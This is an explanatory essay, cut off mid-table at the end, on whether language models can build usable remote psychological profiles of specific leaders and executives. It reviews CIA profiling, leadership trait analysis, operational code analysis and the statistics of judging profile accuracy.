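# Can language models build usable psychological profiles of specific decision-makers?

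## What a remote psychological profile is and what would make it usable

A remote psychological profile is a set of claims about a person's traits, beliefs, motives or decision-making habits, written by someone who has never tested or interviewed that person. The profiler works from speeches, interviews, books, official records and the recollections of people who have met the subject. Political psychologists call this at-a-distance assessment. In the United States the practice goes back to 1943, when Walter Langer wrote a classified study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (Dekleva, 2018) lists Hitler's writings and speeches, films of rallies, medical reports and defectors' accounts among Langer's sources. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who joined the Central Intelligence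 Agency (CIA) in 1965, followed the same model and founded a unit there to profile world leaders. Large language models can now read much of the same material and write a profile in minutes. Whether that profile is usable depends on what the user wants from it.

### Why people profile those they cannot examine

In August 1978, as President Jimmy Carter prepared to host Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David, he told CIA staff that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes how Post's unit prepared the profiles. The analysts combined classified reporting with biographies and press profiles, but Post most valued debriefings of people who had dealt with the leader in person. Few American officials knew Begin, so the analysts relied on his two autobiographical books,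 which show him arguing with his Russian jailers about details of the Soviet legal code. The profiles contrasted Begin's legal precision with the style of Sadat, who hated detail and would make tactical concessions if he believed his larger goals were safe.

Carter wanted some idea of how the other side would react, and to what, as most negotiators would. The CIA still advertises for leadership analysts, who study foreign leaders' worldviews, ambitions and constraints. Its recruitment brochure, *Directorate of Analysis (DA)*, also lists military, economic, scientific and cultural figures among the people they study. The agency has also built a chatbot that answers as foreign leaders, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

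Election campaigns build cruder profiles. Gulf News' *Clinton does exhaustive debate research, Trump scorns it* reports that before the first presidential debate of 2016, Hillary Clinton's advisers consulted psychology experts and the ghostwriter of Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal* to gauge how Trump would respond to attacks. Trump's team prepared its own profile of Clinton's "tells", the words and gestures that supposedly showed she was unsure of an answer, according to Political Wire's *Trump Has a ‘Psychological Profile’ of Clinton* (2016).

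In business the targets are executives. Some investors use AI to analyse executives' language and tone (Reuters, *AI can see through you*, 2021), and researchers have looked for signs of depression in chief executives' voices on earnings calls (Rogelberg, *AI offers a rare look inside the minds of CEOs*, 2025). Academics who study management find personality tests and long interviews expensive and hard to arrange with people at the top of large companies. Gow, Kaplan and colleagues, in *CEO Personality and Firm Policies* (2016), instead trained a statistical model on the conference-call answers of CEOs whose personalities other people had already assessed. They then used the model to score 4,591 further CEOs from 70,329 calls.

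### What a profile contains

Winter's (2011) profile of Barack Obama, *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, divides personality into four elements and uses different evidence for each. Social contexts are the settings that formed a person and those he now acts in. Winter identified Obama's from his biography, including Hawaii, Indonesia, elite schools and community organising in Chicago. Traits are the consistent parts of a person's style that other people can see. Winter considered calmness Obama's most striking trait.

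A profile also covers beliefs and values, which people state fairly openly, so an analyst can look for them directly in speeches and writings. Winter borrowed from an operational code analysis of Obama. This method scores a leader's beliefs about conflict, control and strategy from the verbs in his statements. The analysis portrayed Obama as seeing the political world as hostile and unpredictable but still preferring cooperation to threats.

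Motives are harder to assess because people may not know their own or may not want to admit them. Researchers therefore score a text for imagery of achievement, affiliation (warm relations with others) and power, and ignore the reasons the speaker gives. Winter has scored the first inaugural address of every US president through Obama, which holds the office and the occasion constant. However, Obama's chief speechwriter, Jon Favreau, wrote most of his major speeches, so the scores may reflect Favreau's motives rather than Obama's. Winter replies that Obama chose Favreau for his ability to write what Obama was comfortable saying, and that the two passed the draft of the inaugural back and forth four or five times. That reply is reasonable for a major speech by a trusted speechwriter, but weak for a text that a minister reads out from his department.

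Post's profiles also focused heavily on leaders' decision-making habits, such as whether a leader wants the details, overrides his advisers, or refuses to back down when challenged. Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis is meant to identify similar habits by scoring seven traits from the words leaders use in interviews.

The usual framework for traits in general is the Big Five. Openness means curiosity and a liking for new ideas. Conscientiousness covers self-discipline, care and persistence, and extraversion covers energy and forcefulness in company. Agreeableness is a tendency to trust others and avoid conflict. Neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety, insecurity and hostility, and psychologists call its opposite emotional stability. Everyone gets a score on all five traits, and the scores are meaningful only in comparison with other people's.

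### Checking a profile against something

Psychologists mostly get such scores from self-reports, in which the person answers a questionnaire about himself, or from observer reports, in which somebody else answers it about him. Gow and colleagues tested their model on 28 CEOs of technology firms, whom 246 employees had rated on a ten-item questionnaire. These ratings were the criterion, the outside fact against which a researcher checks a profile. A criterion can also be a self-report or a decision the person makes later.

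Neither self-reports nor observer reports are fully accurate. Gow and colleagues cite research in which observers rated people more accurately than those people rated themselves. But Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, point out that outside raters see only part of a politician and are influenced by their own politics. Self-reports from politicians are scarce, because few of them answer surveys and those who do tend to get very short questionnaires. For the most powerful people, there may be no good measure to check a profile against. Smulowitz (2026), in *Measuring CEO Meanness*, builds a language measure from a small set of CEOs for whom direct assessments exist.

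Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is how far a measure captures what it claims to capture. A reliable measure can still be invalid. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), for example, language models scored interview transcripts with high internal consistency, but their scores agreed poorly with the speakers' questionnaire results. Getting the same profile from a model ten times is therefore evidence of reliability, but not of validity.

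### The lens model

Birkenmaier and Lechner explain the difficulty with a diagram adapted from the "lens model", which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952. The politician's actual personality is on one side of the lens, and an observer, who may be a voter, a researcher or a computer program, is on the other. The observer sees only the cues between them, such as sentences in a speech or gestures in a debate.

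Every cue reflects both the politician's disposition and strategic self-presentation, in which the politician plays up some traits and hides others to appeal to an audience. Birkenmaier and Lechner state that nobody can determine how much each contributes to any given cue. For example, a senator may talk about compassion because they are compassionate or because polls show that voters value it.

An observer can misjudge a trait because the cue is a bad sign of it (a problem of cue validity), since several traits can produce the same behaviour and one trait can lead to many behaviours. The observer may also misread a good cue (a problem of cue utilisation), as when a supporter sees boldness and an opponent sees recklessness in the same remark.

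The mixture is not a problem for Birkenmaier and Lechner, because they set out to measure the personality that politicians show the public. But a negotiator will meet the politician in private, and the politician may perform differently for that audience. Private observation helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Post describes a lunch at which Henry Kissinger toasted Sadat's broad vision of history, Sadat credited Kissinger's negotiating skill, Kissinger returned the compliment, and Sadat's wife sighed, "Oh no, here we go again." Post uses the scene to illustrate Sadat's taste for the big picture, but it is equally good evidence that two practised diplomats were flattering each other.

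### Four things "usable" could mean

People praise profiles for different reasons, and evidence for one kind of usefulness is often no evidence for another. There are at least four separate claims here:

1. The profile describes this person correctly.
2. The description holds across settings and over time.
3. The profile predicts the person's choices better than knowledge of the office and the situation does.
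4. Acting on the profile changes what the person decides.

A profile of a politician can be correct just because it describes politicians in general. Birkenmaier and Lechner cite evidence that politicians score higher than the general population on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, so a writer who knows only the job title can call a politician emotionally stable and probably be right. This is stereotype accuracy. Person-specific accuracy means being right about how this politician differs from others in the same role, and only this kind justifies making a profile. Looking at the individual can even make a judgment less accurate. *Personality and Behavior*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, reports that people who judged strangers from their faces would have been more accurate if they had ignored the faces and guessed from what people in general are like.

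Gow and colleagues found that their language-based trait scores for CEOs were stable over time. Beliefs seem to change more. Thiers (2025), in *Bringing the Leader Back In*, notes that profiles of Vladimir Putin show him growing steadily more adversarial over his years in power, and that leaders in general learn on the job. Post's unit saw Sadat change within months. After his visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, he used the word "I" much more often in his statements. A new role can also make a leader harder to predict. Begin had spent his life in opposition, and the first CIA study of him left open whether he could govern by compromise. A profile built from old speeches may therefore no longer fit the person.

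A profile's predictions should be compared with those of a forecaster who knows the office, the interests at stake and the domestic pressures, but nothing about the leader's personality. If a profile says that a finance minister will resist a budget cut, it may have added nothing, because most finance ministers in that position might resist it. Post concedes that most leadership decisions have several causes, but argues that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. This is plausible, and it means that correctly predicting a leader's behavior at a summit would be little evidence that a profile can predict routine decisions. Dekleva, who writes profiles himself, says that nobody has tested Post's work with rigorous outcome measures and that some of Post's predictions were wrong.

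Influence over the target is the hardest to establish. After thirteen days with Sadat and Begin, Carter said of the profiles that he "wouldn't change a word". He was praising how well they described the two men, and he had read them beforehand and had just got his agreement. There was no second summit without the profiles to compare it with. A good description also doesn't settle what to do. A few months earlier, one senior official had concluded from the same contrast between the two men that nobody should ever bring them together in the same room. Dekleva considers the influence of such profiles on policy impossible to measure. According to the CIA's obituary of Post, doubts about the validity of personality assessments persisted among both intelligence officers and policymakers.

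### What a correlation means for one person

Most studies of accuracy report a correlation, written r, between profile scores and a criterion across many people. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. But someone using a profile is assessing one person, and a correlation such as r = .29 is little help in judging how accurate that person's profile is.

There is a conversion. If the two measures jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the profile puts a randomly chosen person on the correct side of the median is

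1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, introduced this way of expressing a correlation for pairs of people: with r = .40 between the heights of fathers and sons, the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note, explains that the same figure applies to one person being above or below average.

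The formula comes from geometry. If X is the standardised profile score and Y is the standardised criterion, then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is random error unrelated to X. On a plot of X against Z, the points spread evenly in all directions around the centre. One line through the centre separates high X from low X, another separates high Y from low Y, and the angle between them is arccos(r). The profile misclassifies only the people in the two opposite wedges of that angle, which together make up a share arccos(r)/π of the circle. It classifies the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π correctly, which equals the formula above.

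| Correlation r | Chance of the correct side of the median |
|---|---|
| .00 | 50% |
| .10 | 53% |
| .29 | 59% |
| .40 | 63% |
| .60 | 70% |
| .80 | 80% |
| .90 | 86% |

Gow and colleagues tested their method on 28 CEOs and obtained correlations from .23 for agreeableness to .49 for neuroticism, with openness at .29. They call this strong predictive performance, and it is respectable for the field. With correlations of this size, the method would correctly place a CEO above or below average on a trait about 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A whole profile is less likely to be correct. If errors on the five traits were independent, all five placements would be right for roughly 9% of CEOs, compared with 3% for guessing. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the openness correlation runs from about −.09 to .60, which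 corresponds to accuracy from slightly below chance to 70%.

The median is a harsh test in one respect, because many people are close to it and easy to misplace. Profiles do better on people with extreme scores. With r = .60, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the profile has a 93% chance of being above the median on the criterion. With r = .29, the chance is 73%. So a claim that a leader is unusually domineering may deserve more trust than a claim that he is a little less open than his peers, provided the extreme score reflects his personality rather than his public persona.

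Some studies also report a correlation after "correction for attenuation". Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, so the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .70, an observed correlation of .29 becomes .41. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the two measures would correlate if both were free of error, so it overstates the accuracy someone can expect from the actual, error-prone profile.

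## How leadership trait analysis turns a leader's words into scores

Jerrold Post's profiles depended on the judgment of Post and his analysts. Another psychiatrist with the same files might have written something different, and there was no agreed way to tell which was wrong. The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis (LTA) around 1980 while researching how leaders' personalities relate to their governments' foreign policy. LTA replaces much of this judgment with counting. A coder counts certain kinds of words in what a leader has said, following fixed rules, and converts the counts to percentages, so two coders with the same transcripts should produce nearly the same profile.

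### Choosing what to score

Hermann sets out the procedure in a manual, *Assessing Leadership Style* (2002). She prefers interviews to speeches because a speechwriter may have chosen the words, as Jon Favreau did for Obama. Leaders have less control over their wording in an interview because they have to answer at once, often on a subject somebody else chose. But press secretaries rehearse them for the obvious questions, and leaders take some of their vocabulary from the question itself.

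The unit of analysis is one answer to one question. Hermann asks for at least 50 answers of at least 100 words each, or a minimum of 5,000 words. She also wants the answers to span the leader's time in office and cover different topics and settings, so that the profile doesn't rest on a single crisis.

Researchers often can't follow this advice. *Profiling Far‐Right Populist Women Leaders* (Müller and Ehrnst, 2026) scored Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Alice Weidel, along with men from their parties, from 283 party convention speeches and press conferences. Far-right leaders tend to avoid interviews with journalists, so there were fewer of those to use. The transcripts came from video, not the prepared texts, so they include any improvisation, but this doesn't remove the speech-writer's influence.

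### What the coder counts

To score each trait, the coder finds all the words or phrases relevant to it and calculates what share of them meet the rule for a high score.

| Trait | What the coder examines | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs | The leader, or the leader's group, plans or starts an action |
| Need for power | Verbs | The speaker attacks, threatens, gives unrequested advice, tries to control others or worries about reputation |
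| Conceptual complexity | Words that express nuance or certainty | "Possibly", "approximately" or "trend", as against "absolutely", "certainly" or "irreversible" |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me", "my", "mine", "myself" | The leader starts something, speaks as an authority or receives praise |
| Task focus | Words about work or about feelings | "Plan", "proposal" or "achieve", as against "appreciation" or "suffering" |
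| Distrust of others | References to people outside the leader's group | The leader expresses doubt, suspicion or unease about them |
| In-group bias | References to the leader's own group | The leader praises it, stresses its strength or insists on defending its identity |

Suppose a prime minister's answer about trade contains six high-complexity words and four low-complexity words, so its complexity score is 6/10, or 60%. The next answer contains one high-complexity word and four low-complexity words, so it scores 20%. The procedure averages the two scores to get 40%, which means a short answer with few relevant words counts as much as a long one. Pooling the words from both answers would instead give 7/15, or 47%.

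The coder does this for all 50 or more answers and takes the mean. A score from one answer is too imprecise to be of much use. If each of the ten words in the first example were an independent draw from the prime minister's usual speech, the standard error of that 60% would be about 15 percentage points. Averaging 50 such answers would reduce it to about 2 points. Words in the same answer are not independent, so the true error is larger, but the calculation shows why Hermann sets a minimum number of answers.

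### From scores to a leadership style

Like Big Five scores, these percentages need a comparison group. Hermann's manual provides two, one of 87 heads of state and a broader one of 122 political leaders. A score counts as high or low if it is more than one standard deviation above or below the group's average. By these norms, an average of 60% for complexity is high.

The choice of comparison group can change the profile. Müller and Ehrnst compared Le Pen with 284 world leaders and found her self-confidence unremarkable, at 0.31 standard deviations above the average. The same score was high compared with 52 American women leaders, at 1.43 standard deviations above their average.

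Weidel's distrust score was .279, and the men in her party scored .205. Müller and Ehrnst report this gap as only 0.37 standard deviations because they divide it by the standard deviation of the men's scores, .199. The world leaders' scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of about .06 judging from the other published figures, and dividing by that makes the gap about 1.2 standard deviations. So their conclusion that these women differ little from the men around them also depends partly on which standard deviation they use.

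Hermann then combines the traits to answer three questions about how a leader operates. Ozkececi-Taner and Wehner (2025), in *The State of the Art in Foreign Policy Analysis*, summarise the rules:

- **Does the leader respect constraints?** A leader with a strong belief in control and a high need for power should challenge them. A leader who is low on either or both should respect them.
- **Is the leader open to information?** A leader high on both complexity and self-confidence should be open, as should one with high complexity and low self-confidence. A leader low on both should be closed, as should one with high self-confidence and low complexity.
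- **Why does the leader want office?** Task focus separates leaders who want to solve problems from those who care more about relationships. Distrust and in-group bias indicate how threatening they find the world.

Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight leadership styles. For example, Hermann calls a leader "expansionistic" if they challenge constraints, are closed to information and concentrate on problems.

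Under the second rule, whether a leader is open or closed depends only on complexity in all four combinations. Self-confidence matters only when the analyst compares the two scores directly, as Müller and Ehrnst describe. A leader is then open if his complexity is higher than his self-confidence, and closed if it is lower. The analyst has to standardise the scores before comparing them. All three women had higher raw scores for complexity than for self-confidence, which would make them open, but relative to world leaders their self-confidence was higher than their complexity, which would make them closed.

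Turning a scale into a type also discards information. Meloni's complexity score was 0.04 standard deviations above the world average, so a rule that labels her "high" or "low" would assign her a style based on a very small difference.

### What agreement between coders establishes

Hermann reports agreement between coders of 0.78 to 1.00, depending on the trait. She also compared scores from original texts with scores from translations and found average agreement of 0.92. With agreement this high, trained coders can apply the rules in much the same way, and translation need not ruin the scores.

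However, coders' agreement about the words is not evidence that the words reveal the trait. Much of an opposition leader's job is to cast doubt on the government, so two coders will agree that her references to ministers express suspicion. But they may both be recording her role, or the ministers' actual untrustworthiness, rather than a trait of hers.

Hermann checked some profiles against the judgments of people who had dealt with the leaders, and reports agreement of 0.84.

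Reliability also requires that different sets of interviews with the same leader produce the same score, which even perfect agreement between coders can't guarantee. Rasler, Thompson and Chester challenged the reliability of personality scores from interviews in their 1980 paper *Foreign Policy Makers, Personality Attributes, and Interviews*, and Hermann published a reply in the same journal that year. At the time, coding took skilled people a great deal of time, which limited how many interviews anyone could compare.

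### Profiler Plus

Software has removed that limit. Profiler Plus, a program from Social Science Automation, searches a text for the words and phrases listed in a dictionary for each trait and calculates the seven proportions. For *The Traits of Approval*, an undergraduate thesis on American presidents, Bronson (2025) converted interview transcripts to plain text, submitted them through a web portal and received the scores by email. She estimated that hand coding would have taken a team years.

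The program always gives the same text the same score, which eliminates disagreement between coders, but it also repeats the same errors. If the dictionary misclassifies a phrase that a leader uses constantly, scoring more speeches won't average out the error, as it would a human coder's random slips.

Automated scores also need their own norms. Müller and Ehrnst's published figures imply that the 284 leaders in Profiler Plus's comparison group average about 59% on complexity, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Meloni's 59.3% is therefore ordinary, but 60% is high by the norms in Hermann's older manual. Someone who compared the software's scores with those norms would mistake a typical politician for one with unusually high complexity.

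The language of a speech may also affect its scores. Profiler Plus handles English and German, so Müller and Ehrnst translated the French and Italian speeches into English. They checked that their translation choices made no significant difference. But the German politicians, both men and women, had the highest scores of the three countries for need for power and distrust. The leaders of the Alternative für Deutschland may be the most suspicious, or the German dictionary may give higher distrust scores than the English one. A comparison of different people speaking different languages can't separate these explanations. Scoring the same German speeches both in the original and in translation would help.

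Researchers at the University at Albany are building dictionaries for Russian, Arabic and Mandarin. They argue that scoring a leader's original words should give a more accurate profile than scoring a translation. That seems likely for idioms and words that mark certainty. Each new dictionary will still need a comparison group of leaders scored in the same language.

Because scoring takes little effort, researchers have built much larger collections. Schafer and Lambert's *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* is a public dataset with scores for individual speeches, drawn from more than 54 million words. Researchers can also easily profile people from very little text. Bronson used two transcripts for each presidential term, and the shortest was about two paragraphs long. In the PsyCL *FAQ*, Schafer and Lambert call estimates from fewer than 4,000 words unreliable.

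Even 4,000 words may be too few. Müller and Ehrnst cite research by Michael Young, one of the developers of Profiler Plus, in which a leader's cumulative scores settled only after 20,000 to 40,000 words, four to eight times Hermann's minimum. That is several hours of talking. A president speaks enough to meet that requirement, but it would rule out many ministers, officials and executives who rarely speak in public.

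### Whether the scores belong to the person

If LTA measures lasting traits, a leader's scores should not change much from one occasion to another, but scores from single speeches vary widely. Weidel's self-confidence scores had a standard deviation of .264 across speeches, while the world leaders' averages differ from one another by only about .10. One Weidel speech is therefore almost no help in judging where she stands among leaders. Her speeches were short, averaging about 1,200 words. Le Pen's were more than three times as long, and her scores varied about half as much.

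Averaging across speeches reduces sampling error considerably. For Weidel's 54 speeches, the standard error for distrust is about .025. Her score of .279 is about .15 above the world average, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap. Something about Weidel, her party, her language or her situation produces a lot of distrustful sentences.

Müller and Ehrnst report that the scores were stable over time, and they take Young's finding as confirmation that the traits are stable too. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a running average settles as speeches are added. The forty-first speech can move it by only about a fortieth of the difference between that speech's score and the average so far. The average can therefore settle even if the leader speaks quite differently to different audiences. A more direct test would be to score separate blocks of speeches, such as one for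 each year or each kind of audience, and check whether the differences between leaders stay the same.

A leader's scores do shift with the topic. Fouquet and Brummer (2025), in *Distrustful in Domestic Politics, Self-Confident in Foreign Policy*, found that populist leaders' traits differ between the two domains, as the title indicates. They link this to the puzzle of why populists treat their opponents at home far more harshly than established powers abroad, despite describing domestic and foreign elites as one conspiracy.

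The mix of topics in the transcripts can change a leader's score even when the coding is flawless. Suppose a leader scores 25% on distrust when discussing domestic politics and 10% when discussing foreign affairs. If four-fifths of the transcripts are domestic, the overall score is 22%, which is high by current world norms. If four-fifths are foreign, it is 13%, which is average. A diplomat preparing for a summit would want the foreign-policy figure, and mixing in domestic speeches would make the overall score more precise but the profile less relevant.

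A change of office raises the same difficulty. Meloni scored 0.65 standard deviations above the world average on belief in ability to control events, while the men in her party scored 0.53 below it. Müller and Ehrnst suggest that she may be signalling decisiveness to male peers. But her roles could also explain the difference, since she led the party for most of the period and became prime minister in 2022. A prime minister has more occasion to say "we have decided" and "we will build", and those verbs raise the score. Comparing Meloni before and after she took office with men who made the same move would help separate the two explanations.

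Interviews reduce the speechwriter's influence, but leaders still know that voters are listening and may present themselves accordingly. Schafer and Lambert distinguish prepared remarks from spontaneous ones in their data, so researchers can at least check whether a conclusion depends on the kind of text. Evidence on what leaders say when no voters are listening comes mainly from research using the other common method of scoring their words.

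### Operational code analysis

Operational code analysis studies a leader's beliefs instead of traits. Ozkececi-Taner and Wehner trace it to Nathan Leites, who introduced the idea in 1951, and to Alexander George, who organised it in 1969 around two kinds of belief. Philosophical beliefs concern what politics is like, including whether the world is hostile, how predictable it is and how far anyone can control it. Instrumental beliefs concern which tactics work, such as threats or concessions. Stephen Walker and others later made the method quantitative.

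According to a War on the Rocks article that applies the method to Vladimir Putin, the modern version classifies each statement about what a political actor does as either hostile (punishing, threatening or opposing) or cooperative (appealing, promising or rewarding). The coder, now usually the program Profiler Plus, separates statements about other actors from statements about the leader's own side.

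The main philosophical score, P-1, is the cooperative share of a leader's statements about others minus the hostile share. If a president makes 100 such statements and 65 are hostile, P-1 is .35 − .65 = −.30, on a scale from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely friendly). The same calculation for statements about his own side gives I-1, his preferred strategy. A leader with a low P-1 and a high I-1 regards the world as hostile but prefers to cooperate. The analysis mentioned earlier portrayed Obama this way.

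Some of the other scores are further from what their names suggest. P-4 is supposed to capture how much control a leader believes he has over history. It is the number of statements about his own side divided by the number about everyone, so a leader who talks more about his own government's actions gets a higher score. The belief in chance, P-5, comes from two other scores:

P-5 = 1 − (P-3 × P-4)

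Here P-3, the predictability of the political future, depends on how unevenly the statements about others fall across the six categories. A leader with .20 on predictability and .30 on control gets .94 on chance, even if he never mentions luck. The formula's rationale is that a person who can neither predict nor control events may well put them down to chance. But the score reflects the researcher's inference, which the leader may not have made.

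The method also assumes that leaders express their real beliefs in public. Dyson (2017), who profiled Putin from speeches and interviews, states this premise. The assumption is hard to test because records of leaders' private talk are rare. The few examples include aides' notes of Hitler's dinner conversation between 1941 and 1944 and recordings that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson made of some of their meetings.

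Researchers applied operational code analysis to Kennedy's public statements and newly released private records from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at first. His operational code also changed as the crisis went on. This is only one president during a very unusual two weeks, but a Soviet analyst working from the public record would have most wanted an accurate profile in those first days, when public statements were a doubtful guide to what Kennedy was telling his advisers.

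Beliefs may also change for good reasons. Ozkececi-Taner and Wehner describe research by Sercan Canbolat, who used an Arabic version of the method to study what the leaders of Jordan, Syria and Kuwait learned from the Arab uprisings. If leaders learn, a change in their scores doesn't prove that the scores are unreliable, but the scores alone don't show whether a leader's beliefs have changed or he is addressing a different audience.

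### Language models as coders

A language model could take over the coding in either method. An analyst would give it the definitions and an interview, and ask it to mark each relevant phrase with the rule that applies. Unlike a dictionary, the model could use context, for example to tell whether "we" means the government or the whole country. It could also work in the leader's own language without a new dictionary.

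Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a current language model with Profiler Plus or trained human coders on Hermann's seven traits or the operational code, so there is no agreement figure to compare with Hermann's 0.78 to 1.00. The closest work concerns other kinds of political text. Birkenmaier and Lechner tested computational methods on politicians' public personality traits, but the traits they studied were agency and communion, roughly assertiveness and warmth.

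Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, studied whether models follow the definitions in political scientists' coding manuals for protest events, political violence and party manifestos. They noted that there was little evidence that off-the-shelf models apply such definitions faithfully. The models they tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so their accuracy figures would be a poor guide to what the best models can do. Stronger models may still have the problem they identified, though. For example, "need for power" has an ordinary meaning as well as Hermann's technical one, and a model may score a leader's words using the ordinary meaning.

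Famous leaders pose a further risk. A model that recognises Putin's sentences could base a high distrust score on the thousands of articles about him in its training data, without counting anything in the transcript. The score might be right, but the analyst would mistake a summary of Putin's reputation for independent evidence from the transcript. Removing names won't always prevent this, since a well-known speech is easy to recognise. Interviews given after the model's training ended, or interviews with obscure politicians, would be a better test. In both cases, a human coder should check the phrases the model marked.

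The PsyCL scores are an obvious source of training data, and at least one researcher has already applied machine-learning algorithms to them. A model trained on them could match Profiler Plus's scores almost perfectly, but it would then also reproduce the dictionary's mistakes. Its agreement with Profiler Plus would be no better evidence of the leader's personality than agreement between two human coders.

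## Do human profiles agree with people who know the leader?

A profile built by counting a leader's verbs and pronouns is useful only if it matches the person colleagues and negotiators meet. Hermann tested this in a set of studies summarised in her manual. She profiled 21 leaders and used each profile to rate, on a series of scales, how she expected the leader to behave. Journalists and former government officials who had observed or met the leaders also rated them. The correlation between her ratings and theirs averaged 0.84.

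This correlation is extraordinarily high for personality research. But it is probably a different kind from those in the earlier table, which are correlations across people. If it were the same kind, a profile would place a leader on the correct side of the median about 82% of the time. There are also problems with how Hermann obtained it.

### What Hermann's figure measures

Hermann made the ratings herself. LTA has no fixed rule for turning a score, such as 60% for complexity, into a prediction about how a leader will treat an adviser who disagrees with him. The 0.84 therefore measures how well Hermann interpreted the scores, and another analyst might do worse with the same ones.

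She doesn't say in the manual whether she was blind to the leaders' reputations. A specialist on heads of state probably couldn't have been, unless somebody else coded the interviews and gave her the scores without names. If she knew who the leaders were, her ratings may have drawn on years of reading about them. The observers had read the newspapers too, and a journalist who has met a president twice probably knows him mainly from other people's accounts. Some of the agreement could come from both sides knowing the leaders' reputations, even if the word counts contributed nothing.

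Hermann wrote up the studies as contract reports, which don't normally go through peer review. The result may still be right, but outsiders have had little chance to find mistakes in it.

The bigger problem is that Hermann seems to have measured profile agreement, which can be high even when a profile contains nothing specific to the leader. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes profile agreement from trait agreement. To calculate trait agreement, a researcher takes one trait, such as extraversion, and correlates two raters' scores across many people. To calculate profile agreement, the researcher takes one person and correlates the two raters' scores across many traits. Hermann reports an average across the set of leaders, which implies that she calculated a separate correlation for each leader across the rating scales.

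### How a generic profile can score well

Suppose that observers rate two leaders from 0 to 10 on five kinds of behaviour. The numbers here are invented.

| Behaviour | Typical head of state | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends own record | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Seeks publicity | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Reads briefing papers closely | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consults opponents | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Admits mistakes | 1 | 2 | 0 |

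A profiler who knew nothing about either leader could use the "typical head of state" column for both, and it would correlate at 0.95 with the observers' ratings of each leader. If a profiler described both leaders perfectly but swapped the two profiles, the correlation would still be 0.82, almost as high as Hermann's average.

These correlations are high because nearly all heads of state defend their record and few enjoy admitting mistakes. This is stereotype accuracy, a term that goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach's work in 1955. To measure person-specific accuracy, a researcher first subtracts the typical leader's score on each scale. Leader A then has +1, −1, 0, −1 and +1, and Leader B has the same numbers with the signs reversed. A profiler who gave every leader the typical scores now has only zeros, and the correlation for the mixed-up files falls from 0.82 to −1.

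Profile agreement also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, which Cronbach called elevation. If a profiler rates a leader three points too high on every scale, the correlation is still perfect because the scores rise and fall in the same pattern. But someone who used the profile to judge whether the leader ever consults opponents would get the wrong answer.

For several decades, Cronbach's criticism nearly stopped psychologists from studying agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings. Allik and colleagues think this was an overreaction, since the fix is fairly simple. They show that mean profile agreement and mean trait agreement become identical if a researcher standardises the scores so that every trait and every person has the same average and spread.

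Researchers have good reason to use profile agreement because it needs far fewer people. Correlating scores across 30 traits for 11 people gives about as much statistical power as correlating one trait across 300 people. With only 21 leaders, a correlation of .40 on a single trait would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.04 to .71, so Hermann could not have learned much from one trait at a time.

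She could still have checked for stereotype accuracy with the ratings she had. If she used the same scales for every leader, she could have correlated her ratings of each leader with the observers' ratings of the other 20, giving 420 mismatched pairs. An average correlation of 0.30 across those pairs would mean the profiles contained a lot of information about individuals, while an average of 0.80 would mean most of the 0.84 came from knowing what leaders are generally like.

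My guess would be closer to the second, because of how well ordinary acquaintances do.

 

In the studies that Allik and colleagues review, the median agreement between two people rating the same person was about .40 on each of the Big Five, and many of those raters were friends or relatives. If the 0.84 reflected only what distinguishes each leader from the others, Hermann's profiles would have agreed with the observers about twice as well as people who know someone well usually agree with each other about that person. Averaging several observers' ratings of each leader would raise agreement, but probably not by that much. The 0.84 is decent evidence that her profiles were not absurd, but weak evidence that they could distinguish one leader from another.

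### Asking experts to fill in the questionnaire

Many researchers ask experts to complete a personality questionnaire about the leader instead of counting the leader's words. *Assessing the U.S. presidents using the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (Rubenzer, Faschingbauer and Ones, 2000) did this for all 41 presidents up to that time. The inventory's 240 items cover the Big Five and six narrower traits under each. The raters were 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who produced 177 ratings, about four per president. The researchers asked them to describe each man as he was in the five years before he took office, so that his record as president would not influence the ratings.

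Two later papers used these ratings to estimate narrower traits and reported how well pairs of experts agreed: *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013).

| Trait | Average correlation between two experts |
|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism (showy, dominant, immodest) | .68 |
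| Fearless dominance (bold, charming, hard to frighten) | .56 |
| Impulsive antisociality (reckless, manipulative, quick to blame others) | .34 |
| Vulnerable narcissism (insecure, withdrawn) | .33 |
| Core psychopathic traits (callous, guiltless) | .31 |

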